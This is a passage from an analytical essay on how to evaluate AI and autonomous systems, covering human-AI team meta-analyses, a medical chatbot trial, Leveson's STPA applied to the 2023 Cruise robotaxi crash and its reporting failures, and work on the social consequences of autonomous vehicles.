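| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Tested alone, the AI scores 73% on both tasks. Adding people lowered accuracy by 4 points on the reviews and raised it by 17 points on the birds, where the combination also beat the people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The pattern held across all the studies they collected. The combination beat both people and AI alone by an effect size of 0.46 when people were the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

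This is good evidence for the middle claim, since the combined score is not an average of the separate ones. But separate tests still have some value, because someone could have used them to predict the direction of the effect in both tasks. They could not have predicted its size, because results varied a great deal between experiments and the factors the researchers examined explained only part of the variation.

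Combinations of people and AI do better on some kinds of work than on others. On tasks where people create something, such as a text or an image, combinations scored 0.19 above the better party alone. On decision tasks, they scored 0.27 below it. The gain on creative tasks is small enough to be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is not. The researchers suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. On most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to show whether this works.

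Newer AI has not changed the overall result so far. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Results on both measures were better in experiments where people and AI divided the work, though the researchers caution that other features of those experiments might be responsible.

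Another reason for some caution about this update is that AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which usually lags behind the newest models. Of 1,955 comparisons with people alone, only 171 included a test of the AI alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may be unrepresentative.

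For supervised driving, the two meta-analyses support only part of the human-factors argument. They show that people and machines affect each other's performance. But an AI that is right 73% of the time makes plenty of errors for its users to notice, so such experiments provide little evidence about a person who watches a nearly perfect machine for months, which is the situation Bainbridge had in mind.

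### Medical chatbots with and without the public

A trial in *Nature Medicine* found a much larger gap between a machine's score and what people achieved with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine being the patient in written medical scenarios. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

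The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups consulted a large language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave each scenario to the models without a participant.

The models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, while participants who used them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used the models. The gap between the models and their users was smaller for choosing what to do. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time, and their users less than 44.2%, about as often as the control group.

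In the transcripts, the model mentioned a relevant condition at some point in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Some of the loss therefore happened before the model gave an answer, and the rest when participants decided what to take from it. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The models also contributed to the problem by giving inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

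The comparison favors the models somewhat. They received a tidy description written by doctors, which patients at home don't have. The participants were also acting, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a real headache would. But the control group was acting too, and it did better. Ordinary medical benchmarks test models under much the same favorable conditions, so the effect of those conditions is part of what the trial reveals.

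Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions did not predict how participants would do, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their scores across the scenarios were unrelated to the real ones. This shows that a developer has to check simulated people against real ones before relying on them. It doesn't show that Waymo's simulated pedestrians are as unrealistic as these patients, since crossing a road is quite different from describing symptoms.

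The trial took place between August and October 2024, so its models are now old. Nobody seems to have repeated it with newer models and members of the public. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but did not know whether users would benefit. We cannot find that out by testing models alone. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement among the newer ones, the best of which scored 78%. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) used models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and tested behaviour more relevant to the problem, such as whether they ask key questions before advising. A model that asks better questions might well get better information from patients, but only a trial with patients could confirm this.

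*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a result in the other direction, from a trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. Medical students may know better than the public which details to give a model and which of its suggestions to take seriously. If so, how much a model helps depends on who is using it, which fits the human-factors view. The comparison shows that the model helped the students, but it doesn't show whether they did better than the model would have done alone.

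### The case for removing the person

Developers can reply to much of this evidence that if people get bored, lose their skills and override good advice, a machine that is good enough should work without them. The hotel reviews support this argument, since the AI did best there when nobody interfered. Two earlier medical experiments that Bean and colleagues cite also support it. Radiologists reading X-rays and physicians making diagnoses did worse with an AI's help than the AI did alone.

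Bainbridge herself accepted a version of the reply. She wrote that when a failure develops within seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs. She added that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Many dangers on the road develop within seconds, so her argument seems to favour a Level 4 car over one that hands control to a person in an emergency.

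Even a bored supervisor prevents some failures. In the earlier example, the machine errs once in 100,000 miles and she catches 20% of its errors, so she prevents one failure in every 500,000 miles. Removing her makes the car safer only if she causes failures more often than that, for instance by grabbing the wheel when the software was right. If the machine improved to one error in a million miles and she still caught 20%, she would prevent only one failure in 5 million miles, and even rare mistakes by her would outweigh her help. The case for removing her therefore gets stronger as the machine improves, but a developer still needs to measure how often she prevents failures and how often she causes them, which tests of the machine alone cannot do.

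The reply also doesn't apply to some tasks. Nobody can take the patient out of a medical consultation, because the patient has the symptoms and decides whether to go to hospital. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety can also rule out full automation, in which case it makes sense to ask only whether the person does better with the AI than alone.

Driverless cars are a better candidate for separate evaluation. Once the safety driver leaves, the supervisor arithmetic no longer applies to the driving, and it becomes much more reasonable to judge the software as a driver, as the examiner does. The company still employs remote assistants, who receive questions about situations they have not been watching develop. Their problem resembles that of Bainbridge's operator, who lacks the half hour needed to prepare, but it is less dangerous if the car can wait safely for an answer.

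## The view that safety belongs to the whole system of control

Remote assistants share control of driverless cars with managers, who decide how many to run, and regulators, who decide whether the company may run any. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats all these people and the driving software as controllers. On her account, safety depends on whether the controllers together keep the system out of dangerous states, so an evaluator has to examine how they direct and inform one another.

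### Accidents as failures of control

Accident investigators traditionally look for a chain of events that starts with something breaking or somebody making a mistake. Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that this approach explains some accidents badly, including those in which every part does what its designers specified. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) presents Leveson's argument as seven lessons, starting with the claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

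A thermostat hung above a radiator can leave a house cold because it measures the warm air there. The thermometer reads correctly, the switch works and the boiler lights on command, so an inspector who tested each part would find nothing wrong. A part can also be unreliable without being dangerous. A lift whose brakes clamp on whenever the power fails may strand people every week without dropping them.

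Leveson describes such systems as loops, in which a controller acts on a process, observes the result and acts again. The controller may be a program, a remote assistant or a government agency. Dobbe lists four things a controller needs: a goal (including limits it must respect), a way to affect the process, feedback about the process, and a model of how the process behaves. A manager's model is what she believes about how her cars behave. The thermostat has all four things, but its model is wrong because it treats the air beside it as typical of the house. Leveson thinks accidents often happen because a controller's model is wrong.

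Engineers who work on hazards that arise without a malfunction already accept much of this view for the car itself, and Leveson extends it to people and organisations. She also claims that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. Dobbe quotes this claim without figures. If it is roughly right, checking software against its specification will miss most of what makes it dangerous.

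### The four steps of the analysis

Leveson turned this account into a procedure, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers can use before anything goes wrong. They could use it, for example, to analyse how a robotaxi behaves after a collision.

Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. One hazard is the car moving while somebody is lying under it. Analysts then turn the hazard into a constraint that the car must not move until it is clear that nobody is there. The designers can't stop other drivers from knocking people over, but they can decide what their own car does next.

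The second step is to draw the control structure. The driving software commands the motor and brakes and receives data from the sensors. Remote assistants send the car instructions and receive its video. Managers set the rules for both and receive incident reports, while regulators grant or suspend permits and receive the company's crash reports. The drawing shows commands going down and feedback coming up, so analysts can notice missing feedback before anyone gets hurt.

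In the third step, analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA has four categories of unsafe control action, shown here for the command to pull over after a collision.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The car stays in a fast lane after a scrape, and a lorry hits it |
| Given when unsafe | The car pulls over with a person underneath |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The car pulls over before a remote assistant has seen the video |
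| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The car stops halfway across a cycle lane, or keeps going after its wheels meet resistance |

The first row is a reason to pull over quickly, and the next two are reasons to wait. The analysis reveals this conflict to the designers but doesn't show how to resolve it.

Finally, analysts look for causes. The car might pull over with someone underneath because no sensor covers that space, the software misjudged where the impact was, or nobody considered the case when writing the rule. Each cause suggests a requirement, such as another sensor or a rule that the car wait for a remote assistant.

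### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over in San Francisco with a person underneath. Cruise (2024) later released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024) reviews both and advises readers to assume that they show Cruise in the best possible light. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators.

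At 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The robotaxi accelerated while she crossed its lane because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

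The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had, and a front wheel ran over her. It stopped, but about a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped again when a mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered a fault response. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Cruise had programmed several responses to a collision, including an emergency stop and a milder one in which the car pulls over into the outermost lane. The software selected a response based partly on the location of the impact, which it worked out from tracking data recorded just before the collision. The car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact and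 selected the pullover response. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. Most of this fits Leveson's account, but the map label was an ordinary error in one part of the system.

It is disputed whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Cruise announced that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision may not have been avoidable. It estimated that human drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and over a second more to brake, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also calculated that the car would have missed her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. The car sent its first braking command about half a second later. Koopman adds that the software had predicted crossing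 paths for the woman and the Nissan but did not account for a possible collision between them. He also objects that Exponent holds the car to a robot's standard at some points and a human's at others.

Compared with a human driver, the car may have passed the first part of this test, but it clearly failed the second. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

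### What the company knew and told regulators

Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within about five seconds, by which time it was already pulling over. According to an employee's interview notes, one assistant saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. Quinn Emanuel never managed to speak to that assistant, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

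The 14-second video that the car sent to staff ended before the dragging began. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, but on Cruise's instructions he brought his phone to the company instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer worked out from technical data what had happened. The full video had been ready since 2:14, but nobody received a notification until 6:28.

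Senior managers had meanwhile spent the night trying to correct news reports that left out the Nissan. More than 100 employees heard about the dragging at meetings that morning. Leadership decided not to amend its public statement, and staff went on telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately. Engineers also asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall record, and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case".

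Cruise briefed officials in four meetings that day. Its staff planned to play the full video without explaining it. In three meetings, including those with the federal road safety agency (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, a poor internet connection interrupted or may have interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. In the fourth, the video played properly, and city officials immediately asked why the car had moved again.

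Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Before filing the second, a paralegal asked colleagues for any updates on the incident, and on the pedestrian in particular. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported no updates. Cruise's rules required a supervisor's approval only if he thought he had something new to add. This shows Leveson's point better than the software does, because the paralegal followed the procedure and the agency still received a false account.

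Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead, and noted that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video that same afternoon. The firm blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The Department of Motor Vehicles, which had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise then paused its driverless cars everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. In January, Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, and that Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle cover-up allegations that could bring a fine of $1.5 million.

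### The crash at four levels

Koopman doesn't use STPA, but the facts that he and the company's investigators collected fit its last two steps.

| Controller | Unsafe action or omission | Kind | Wrong belief or missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Pulled over with a person underneath | Given when unsafe | Recorded a side impact; the map mislabelled the lane's edge |
| Remote and incident staff | Did not call emergency services or alert managers to the dragging | Not given | The video ended too early; no reliable route from contractors to the crisis team |
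| Management | Kept the fleet running and did not tell regulators about the dragging | Not given | Treated the crash as a freak event; assumed that the video would inform regulators |
| Regulators | Suspended the permit three weeks after the crash | Given at the wrong time | Cruise's briefings and early reports left out the dragging |

The first row supports testing the software as a driver. A developer could simulate a person under the car and see what the software does, and Cruise stated in its recall that its updated software would have kept the car still. The other rows don't change how well the car drove, but they explain why Cruise's driverless cars stayed on California's streets for three weeks after its engineers had traced the dragging. The public's exposure to the fault depended on the software, the managers and the regulators, so a score for the software alone would leave out most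 of what determined that exposure.

Feedback to the regulator was also weak by design, at least as Cruise understood the rules. California's crash form for autonomous vehicles has space for a written account of what happened. Cruise didn't file one because it believed the form applied only to cars on a testing permit, and the robotaxi had a deployment permit. On that reading, a company had to describe fewer of its crashes on this form once its cars left testing. An analyst who drew the control structure beforehand could have found this gap without foreseeing any particular crash.

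### Macrae's five sources of risk

Some of what went wrong at Cruise is hard to represent as a command or as feedback. An "us versus them" attitude, for instance, affects what people pass on through every channel. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, developed a broader set of categories from 48 reports on the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. He labelled each factor that the investigators, the company and the press had described, then merged the labels into a coherent set of five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The Cruise crash provides examples of all five, if their names are taken in their ordinary sense.

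- Structural: Cruise split its response between contractors in Arizona, contractors on the street and employees scattered around the country.
- Organisational: staff abandoned the plan for major incidents because, one of them said, it was "too manually intensive".
- Technological: the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact.
- Epistemic, which concerns what people know and can find out: managers at first had only a video that ended too early, and some staff dismissed the idea of tracking such a pedestrian as an "insane hypothetical".
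- Cultural: managers saw the press and some city officials as enemies.

The headings fit a second crash, which supports them only mildly because they are broad enough to fit almost any crash. They also overlap. The gap between the contractors and the crisis team could be structural or organisational, and it is partly epistemic. The list is probably most useful for prompting investigators to look beyond the technology when they might otherwise stop there. Leveson would not object to the cultural heading, since one of her seven lessons is about blame and safety culture, and Dobbe considers it the most crucial.

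### System safety for AI

Dobbe argues that Leveson's lessons apply equally to AI systems other than vehicles. One of his examples is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Its developers may adjust the model until it satisfies a fairness metric. But if officers already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next version. The developers can test each version for fairness without examining this feedback loop.

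Dobbe also applies the four things a controller needs to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a real counterpart to Kudina and van de Poel's welfare example. Officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, with the help of a system that classified people by risk. In his analysis, the system relied on inputs it had no legitimate basis for using, took no account of what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards to prevent one. If its designers had treated a wrongful accusation as a hazard, they would have had to provide a way to appeal. The diagnosis is persuasive, although lawyers could have recommended an appeal without control theory.

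Machine learning makes the method harder to apply. Developers usually train a model to maximise a single score, which can make dangerous outputs rarer but can't rule them out. Dobbe wrote in 2022 that nobody had a workable and scalable way to build firm constraints into such models. He therefore recommends safeguards outside the model, such as a fail-safe that takes over when the model goes wrong. A fail-safe needs the same analysis as the rest of the system because it can also cause harm, as in the Cruise crash, where the car pulled over after the collision as a safety measure.

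Engineers can list many of the states that a car must never be in, but it is much less clear how anyone would complete such a list for a general-purpose chatbot that people use for homework, medical questions and writing code. Dobbe thinks this lack of clear safety requirements makes large language models unsafe by design. A sceptic could equally conclude that STPA suits only systems with a specific purpose.

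### Prediction or hindsight

The control view may explain accidents too easily, because if every accident counts as a failure of control, no accident could show that the view is wrong. After any crash, an investigator can find a manager who might have asked another question or a regulator who might have acted sooner. Dobbe warns that hindsight leads investigators to blame operators for choices that made sense at the time, and the same warning applies when they blame managers higher up. His examples, which also include two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, all concern harms that people already knew about. They show that the method can organise what went wrong, which is much easier than finding it in advance.

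STPA should therefore be judged on whether it finds hazards earlier, or finds more of them, than other methods do. The table of ways in which pulling over can go wrong is weak evidence that it does, since anyone who writes it today knows how the Cruise crash ended. Still, finding the dangerous entry requires no special insight, only combining one command with one of the four kinds of unsafe action. Cruise had already partly addressed this hazard by designing its software to make an emergency stop after the most serious collisions. But it lacked a good answer to the fourth step's question of what happens if the software misidentifies the kind of collision.

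Defenders of the method can add that it doesn't require anyone to predict the trigger. Cruise's staff thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to foresee that a person would fly off one car and land in front of another. They may have been right, but Koopman's rule doesn't depend on such foresight. Under his rule, a car shouldn't move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone under the car, is unambiguous. The rule would also cover a cyclist who slid under the car or a child who crawled there. This is an advantage over a library of scenarios like Waymo's, which covers only the kinds of conflict that somebody has listed.

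However, a list of hazards doesn't show which ones matter most. Suppose a car has 50 commands, each of which can be unsafe in four ways in 20 different situations. That gives 4,000 entries, and a company can't spend equally on all of them. Ranking them requires estimating how likely and how severe each one is, but Leveson doubts that probabilities are the best way to understand risk. Cruise's constraint also had a drawback, because a car that waits after every bump will block more streets. Koopman suspects that public anger about stranded robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. If so, feedback about one hazard made another worse. STPA can reveal such a trade-off, but designers still need to know how often each kind of harm would occur.

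Leveson's doubts about probability are more convincing when applied to the decision to keep the fleet running. The crash was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, but by the calculation behind RAND's 435 million miles, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of nearly one per million miles. The engineers also knew by then how the dragging had happened, and a known fault that can recur is a reason to act even when the record is too short to estimate how often it will.

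### How far analysts agree

If two competent teams analysed the same car and found different hazards, a regulator would not know how much to trust either. The Cruise crash offers an imperfect comparison, since three groups examined it but none used STPA. Exponent concluded that the root cause of the dragging was the car mistaking the collision for a side impact. Quinn Emanuel, which was investigating the company's dealings with regulators, found failures of leadership. Koopman criticised the software, the leadership and the decision to put the cars on the road without safety drivers. In a later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he repeats that either a safety driver or waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

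Much of this disagreement comes from what Cruise asked its investigators to examine. Both commissioned analyses excluded the company's wider safety processes, so neither was likely to criticise the removal of safety drivers. Analysts who use STPA must also choose what to include when they draw the control structure. Dobbe advises them to include the conditions that the designers have some control over, but a company that pays for the analysis may take a narrow view of what it controls.

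Disagreement about labels matters less. One analyst might say that the robotaxi pulled over when it was unsafe to do so, and another that it pulled over too early, before an assistant had looked, but both would probably write the same constraint. Exponent, Koopman and Cruise's recall notice all treat pulling over as the wrong response to the crash. A fair test of the method would have several teams write constraints for the same design before release, then compare those constraints with each other and, later, with what went wrong on the road.

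Dobbe concedes that applying the method to AI is not straightforward and that people can use it irresponsibly. He adds that such modelling always redraws or reinforces power relations, and that analysts should say so openly. Power is involved from the first step, because somebody has to decide which losses count. San Francisco's fire department would list a blocked fire engine, and a robotaxi company might list damage to its reputation. Analysts can use STPA to trace the causes of either loss, but not to decide whose list to use.

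## The view that evaluation must include social consequences

A city could lose a bus route because its passengers have switched to robotaxis, and its taxi drivers could lose income, even if the robotaxis never crash. Supporters of the fourth view think an evaluation should cover such effects, along with benefits such as a blind person being able to cross town alone. They want to evaluate whether and where the cars should run as well as how they drive.

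Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *Nature* that evaluations of autonomous systems must include their social consequences. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that summer. They wrote that hospitals and courts were already using autonomous systems, but that there was no agreed method for assessing the systems' lasting effects on people.

### Compliance, values in design and thought experiments

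Crawford and Calo thought people dealt with the social effects of AI in three main ways. They considered all three valuable but insufficient, even in combination.

The most common approach was to release a system, comply with the law and industry practice, and fix problems as they came up. In 2015, for example, Google changed its image-recognition software after the software labelled an African American couple as gorillas. Such a fix can be quick, but somebody has to be harmed and complain first. Compliance is therefore a poor way to catch slow changes that no single incident reveals, such as a gradual loss of bus passengers.

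Designers can also ask the people a system will affect what they care about, perhaps in focus groups, and build those values in. Crawford and Calo wanted developers to do more of this, but objected that the method often assumes the system will be built. For example, developers might ask a focus group how to improve a robotaxi's doors without asking whether its members would rather have more buses.

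Thought experiments, finally, had dominated public debate. In the trolley problem, which dates from 1967, a person can let a runaway trolley hit five workers or divert it towards one. Commentators had adapted it to ask whom a driverless car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. Crawford and Calo found this question too narrow to help much in judging whether to invest in driverless cars or public transport, how safe a car must be before it goes on the road, or how the cars will affect congestion, the environment and employment.

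Someone can find the trolley problem interesting and still agree with all of this, since it doesn't have to be the only question about driverless cars. But the trolley problem concerns a rare emergency, while a change in traffic could affect everyone in a city every day.

### What social-systems analysis adds

Crawford and Calo proposed a fourth approach, social-systems analysis, which "thinks through all the possible effects of AI systems on all parties". It applies when people conceive, design, deploy or regulate a system. They did not give a procedure for each stage, but it is easy to see how the approach would apply to robotaxis.

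At conception, a city could compare robotaxis with other ways of spending the same money. During design, the developer could check whether a wheelchair user can board without a driver's help. After deployment, researchers could follow traffic, bus use and drivers' earnings for several years instead of waiting for complaints. Regulators could decide whether residents are entitled to an explanation of how the service treats their neighbourhood. Crawford and Calo raised the same issue about finance, where wealthy investors could get explanations of decisions but people who were denied small loans often could not.

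One of their examples was software that Chicago used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that it made some people more likely to be targeted by the police but did not reduce crime. Researchers doing a social-systems analysis would look at the history behind the police data and might consult the neighbourhoods concerned. They would also ask whether the police used similar software to predict which officers would commit misconduct. Even perfectly accurate predictions would not explain why the police applied the software to residents and not to themselves.

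Nobody can literally consider all effects on all parties, and critics object that such an evaluation has no natural end.

### An accurate model with dangerous advice

Crawford and Calo's best example for evaluators is a model that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. According to a 2015 study, it worked well in most situations but recommended that doctors send patients with asthma home, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital automatically sent these patients to intensive care, so its records rarely showed them needing further care, and the model learned from those records to classify them as low risk.

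An example with invented numbers shows why an ordinary test would miss this. Suppose 20% of asthma patients develop complications with ordinary care but only 5% do in intensive care, while the rate for everyone else is 10%. The model correctly learns that asthma patients in this hospital do better than the others. If its developers test it on more records from the same hospital, the prediction holds up, because those asthma patients went to intensive care too. But if doctors follow the model and stop sending asthma patients there, they remove the treatment that made its predictions accurate, and the rate rises from 5% to at least 20%.

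So the evaluator has to know how the hospital works, but this is much weaker than the strong claim. A doctor who saw the rule about asthma would probably notice the mistake, and engineers could have recorded which treatment each patient received. Crawford and Calo would also examine the insurance policies that affect who gets into the records, which most engineers would not think to do.

### The abstraction traps

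Computer scientists often practice abstraction, treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this goes wrong when the goal is fairness, because fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, not of the software they use. They describe five traps, illustrated mostly with software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court if released before trial.

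The framing trap is the mistake of leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. Suppose software recommends releasing 60% of defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow every recommendation for one group but overrule a quarter of the recommended releases in the other. As a result, 60% of the first group and 45% of the second are released, even though the software recommended the same rate for both. This is the middle claim applied to a judge instead of a safety driver.

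The portability trap is reusing a system where its assumptions no longer hold. Selbst and colleagues give the example of light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for West Africa. The equipment failed there because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for electricity. The formalism trap is treating one mathematical definition of fairness as a complete account of it, and the solutionism trap is never considering that the best answer may involve no new technology.

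The ripple effect trap is the failure to consider how a new system changes the behaviour and values of the people it joins. It matters most for driverless cars. A judge who sees a risk score may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it, and her habits may shift over the years. Arrested people might start lying on the questionnaire behind the score once they learn that the number of their friends who have been arrested counts against them. Software that scores how dangerous someone is can also change the court's priorities, because it may lead judges to think less about rehabilitation, which has no score.

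Some of these effects are hard to see before release. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies, which could show whether judges follow the scores at first but not how their habits change over ten years. Selbst and colleagues also point to recurring patterns, such as groups using new equipment to argue for more power. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians fought over who could run the machines and interpret the results.

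Their remedy is more modest than Crawford and Calo's. They admit that including everyone would destroy the benefits of abstraction, so they recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element and stating where it lies. Testing a robotaxi together with its remote assistants would meet that standard. But they also want designers to start with the solutionism trap and ask whether to build the system at all, which can't be settled by testing the finished system.

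### What an "autonomous" car depends on

Designers of driverless cars make a similar abstraction when they describe the car as self-sufficient. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) reports on about 50 anonymous interviews, held between 2019 and 2021, with developers, academics, policymakers and others. Tennant and Stilgoe use "attachments", a term from the sociologist Bruno Latour, for the people, objects and institutions that a technology depends on.

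Most developers used detailed maps that show, to the centimetre, where fixed objects should be. One interviewee described a car that stopped because wind had knocked a traffic light out of position and the street no longer matched the map. A prototype Volvo failed while carrying the mayor of Los Angeles because the lane markings were obscured, and the Volvo team blamed the road. Self-driving cars also depend on traffic rules, on other people behaving predictably, and on work that passengers never see, such as that of a team of 100 people in India who labelled sensor data for one company's maps.

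Some developers planned to overcome these attachments with more data and computing power, and one said that pedestrians wouldn't have to do anything differently. Others accepted them as limits and launched in one place at a time. A third group wanted to simplify the streets. One researcher said his job would be much easier if people agreed to cross only at zebra crossings, and another thought self-driving vehicles needed places where pedestrians were not allowed.

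An examiner could reply that human drivers also need lane markings and predictable road users around them, and can still be tested. This is right as far as it goes. Dependence on a map or a painted line supports only the weak claim, that a test result holds where the map is current and the line is visible. The strong claim, that evaluation must include social consequences, applies when someone has to pay for the paint or pedestrians have to give up crossing where they like. Tennant and Stilgoe mainly fear that cities will commit themselves to the cars before anyone discusses these demands, and will then have to adapt to them.

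Some adaptations to autonomous systems have other benefits, and a city might want them anyway. One developer pointed out that separate cycle lanes and protected crossings, which help driverless cars, also make streets safer in general.

The interviews took place when the industry was retreating from its early promises. Waymo's driverless service then covered about 50 square miles of suburban Arizona. It has since spread to streets that are much harder to drive on, including San Francisco's, so the interviewees who expected driverless cars to remain in small, controlled areas were too pessimistic. But Waymo has expanded by preparing for particular cities, which fits Tennant and Stilgoe's view that the useful question is where the cars can work rather than when they will arrive.

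### Criticism of the automation levels

Tennant and Stilgoe also criticise how developers use SAE's levels. The industry usually presents the levels as leading up to Level 5, a car that can drive everywhere in all conditions. Taken literally, this description means that the car would need no help from human operators, infrastructure or other road users.

SAE International doesn't endorse this interpretation, but numbering the levels from 0 to 5 makes them look like successive steps, however they are defined. The levels also don't account for who maintains the maps and road markings.

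SAE asks developers to state the operating domain, which should help, but Tennant and Stilgoe found that developers had reasons to be vague about it. One said that the details were partly proprietary. The head of a start-up that had chosen to work only on motorways said investors took this as an admission that his engineers weren't good. Many developers were also discovering the limits of their domain by testing, although they had supposedly designed for those limits from the start. Even a careful map can't fully describe a domain, because the same street may have a traffic jam one day and a parade the next.

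### Effects on traffic and access

Researchers who study how people and autonomous machines interact have mostly looked at small encounters, such as a driverless car merging in front of another driver. Andrus, Dean and colleagues say in *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) that the effects on a whole population need more investigation. They mention routing and induced demand, the extra travel people do when travelling gets easier. Waymo may catch a car that blocks a junction through its target rates for delays to other vehicles, but a thousand cars could clog a city centre even if they all drove perfectly.

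Gilbert (2022), in *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, summarises a paper he wrote with four colleagues on how designers could take responsibility for such effects. He sorts these effects into technical, sociotechnical and social problems. Technical problems only need someone to implement a solution. Sociotechnical problems need someone to justify controlling the effect first, and social problems have no agreed definition. For instance, designers could already measure how a fleet affects air quality, but mining cobalt for the fleet's batteries raises political and legal questions about supply chains.

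Gilbert warns that even electric fleets could increase greenhouse gas emissions if they made traffic so efficient that roads held twice as many cars. This is far from certain, because doubling the number of cars raises emissions only if each electric car accounts for more than half the emissions of an old one, which depends heavily on how the electricity is generated. Topcu and colleagues worry that people who own driverless cars may travel more because time in a traffic jam is no longer wasted, though they think autonomous vehicles could save energy in other scenarios.

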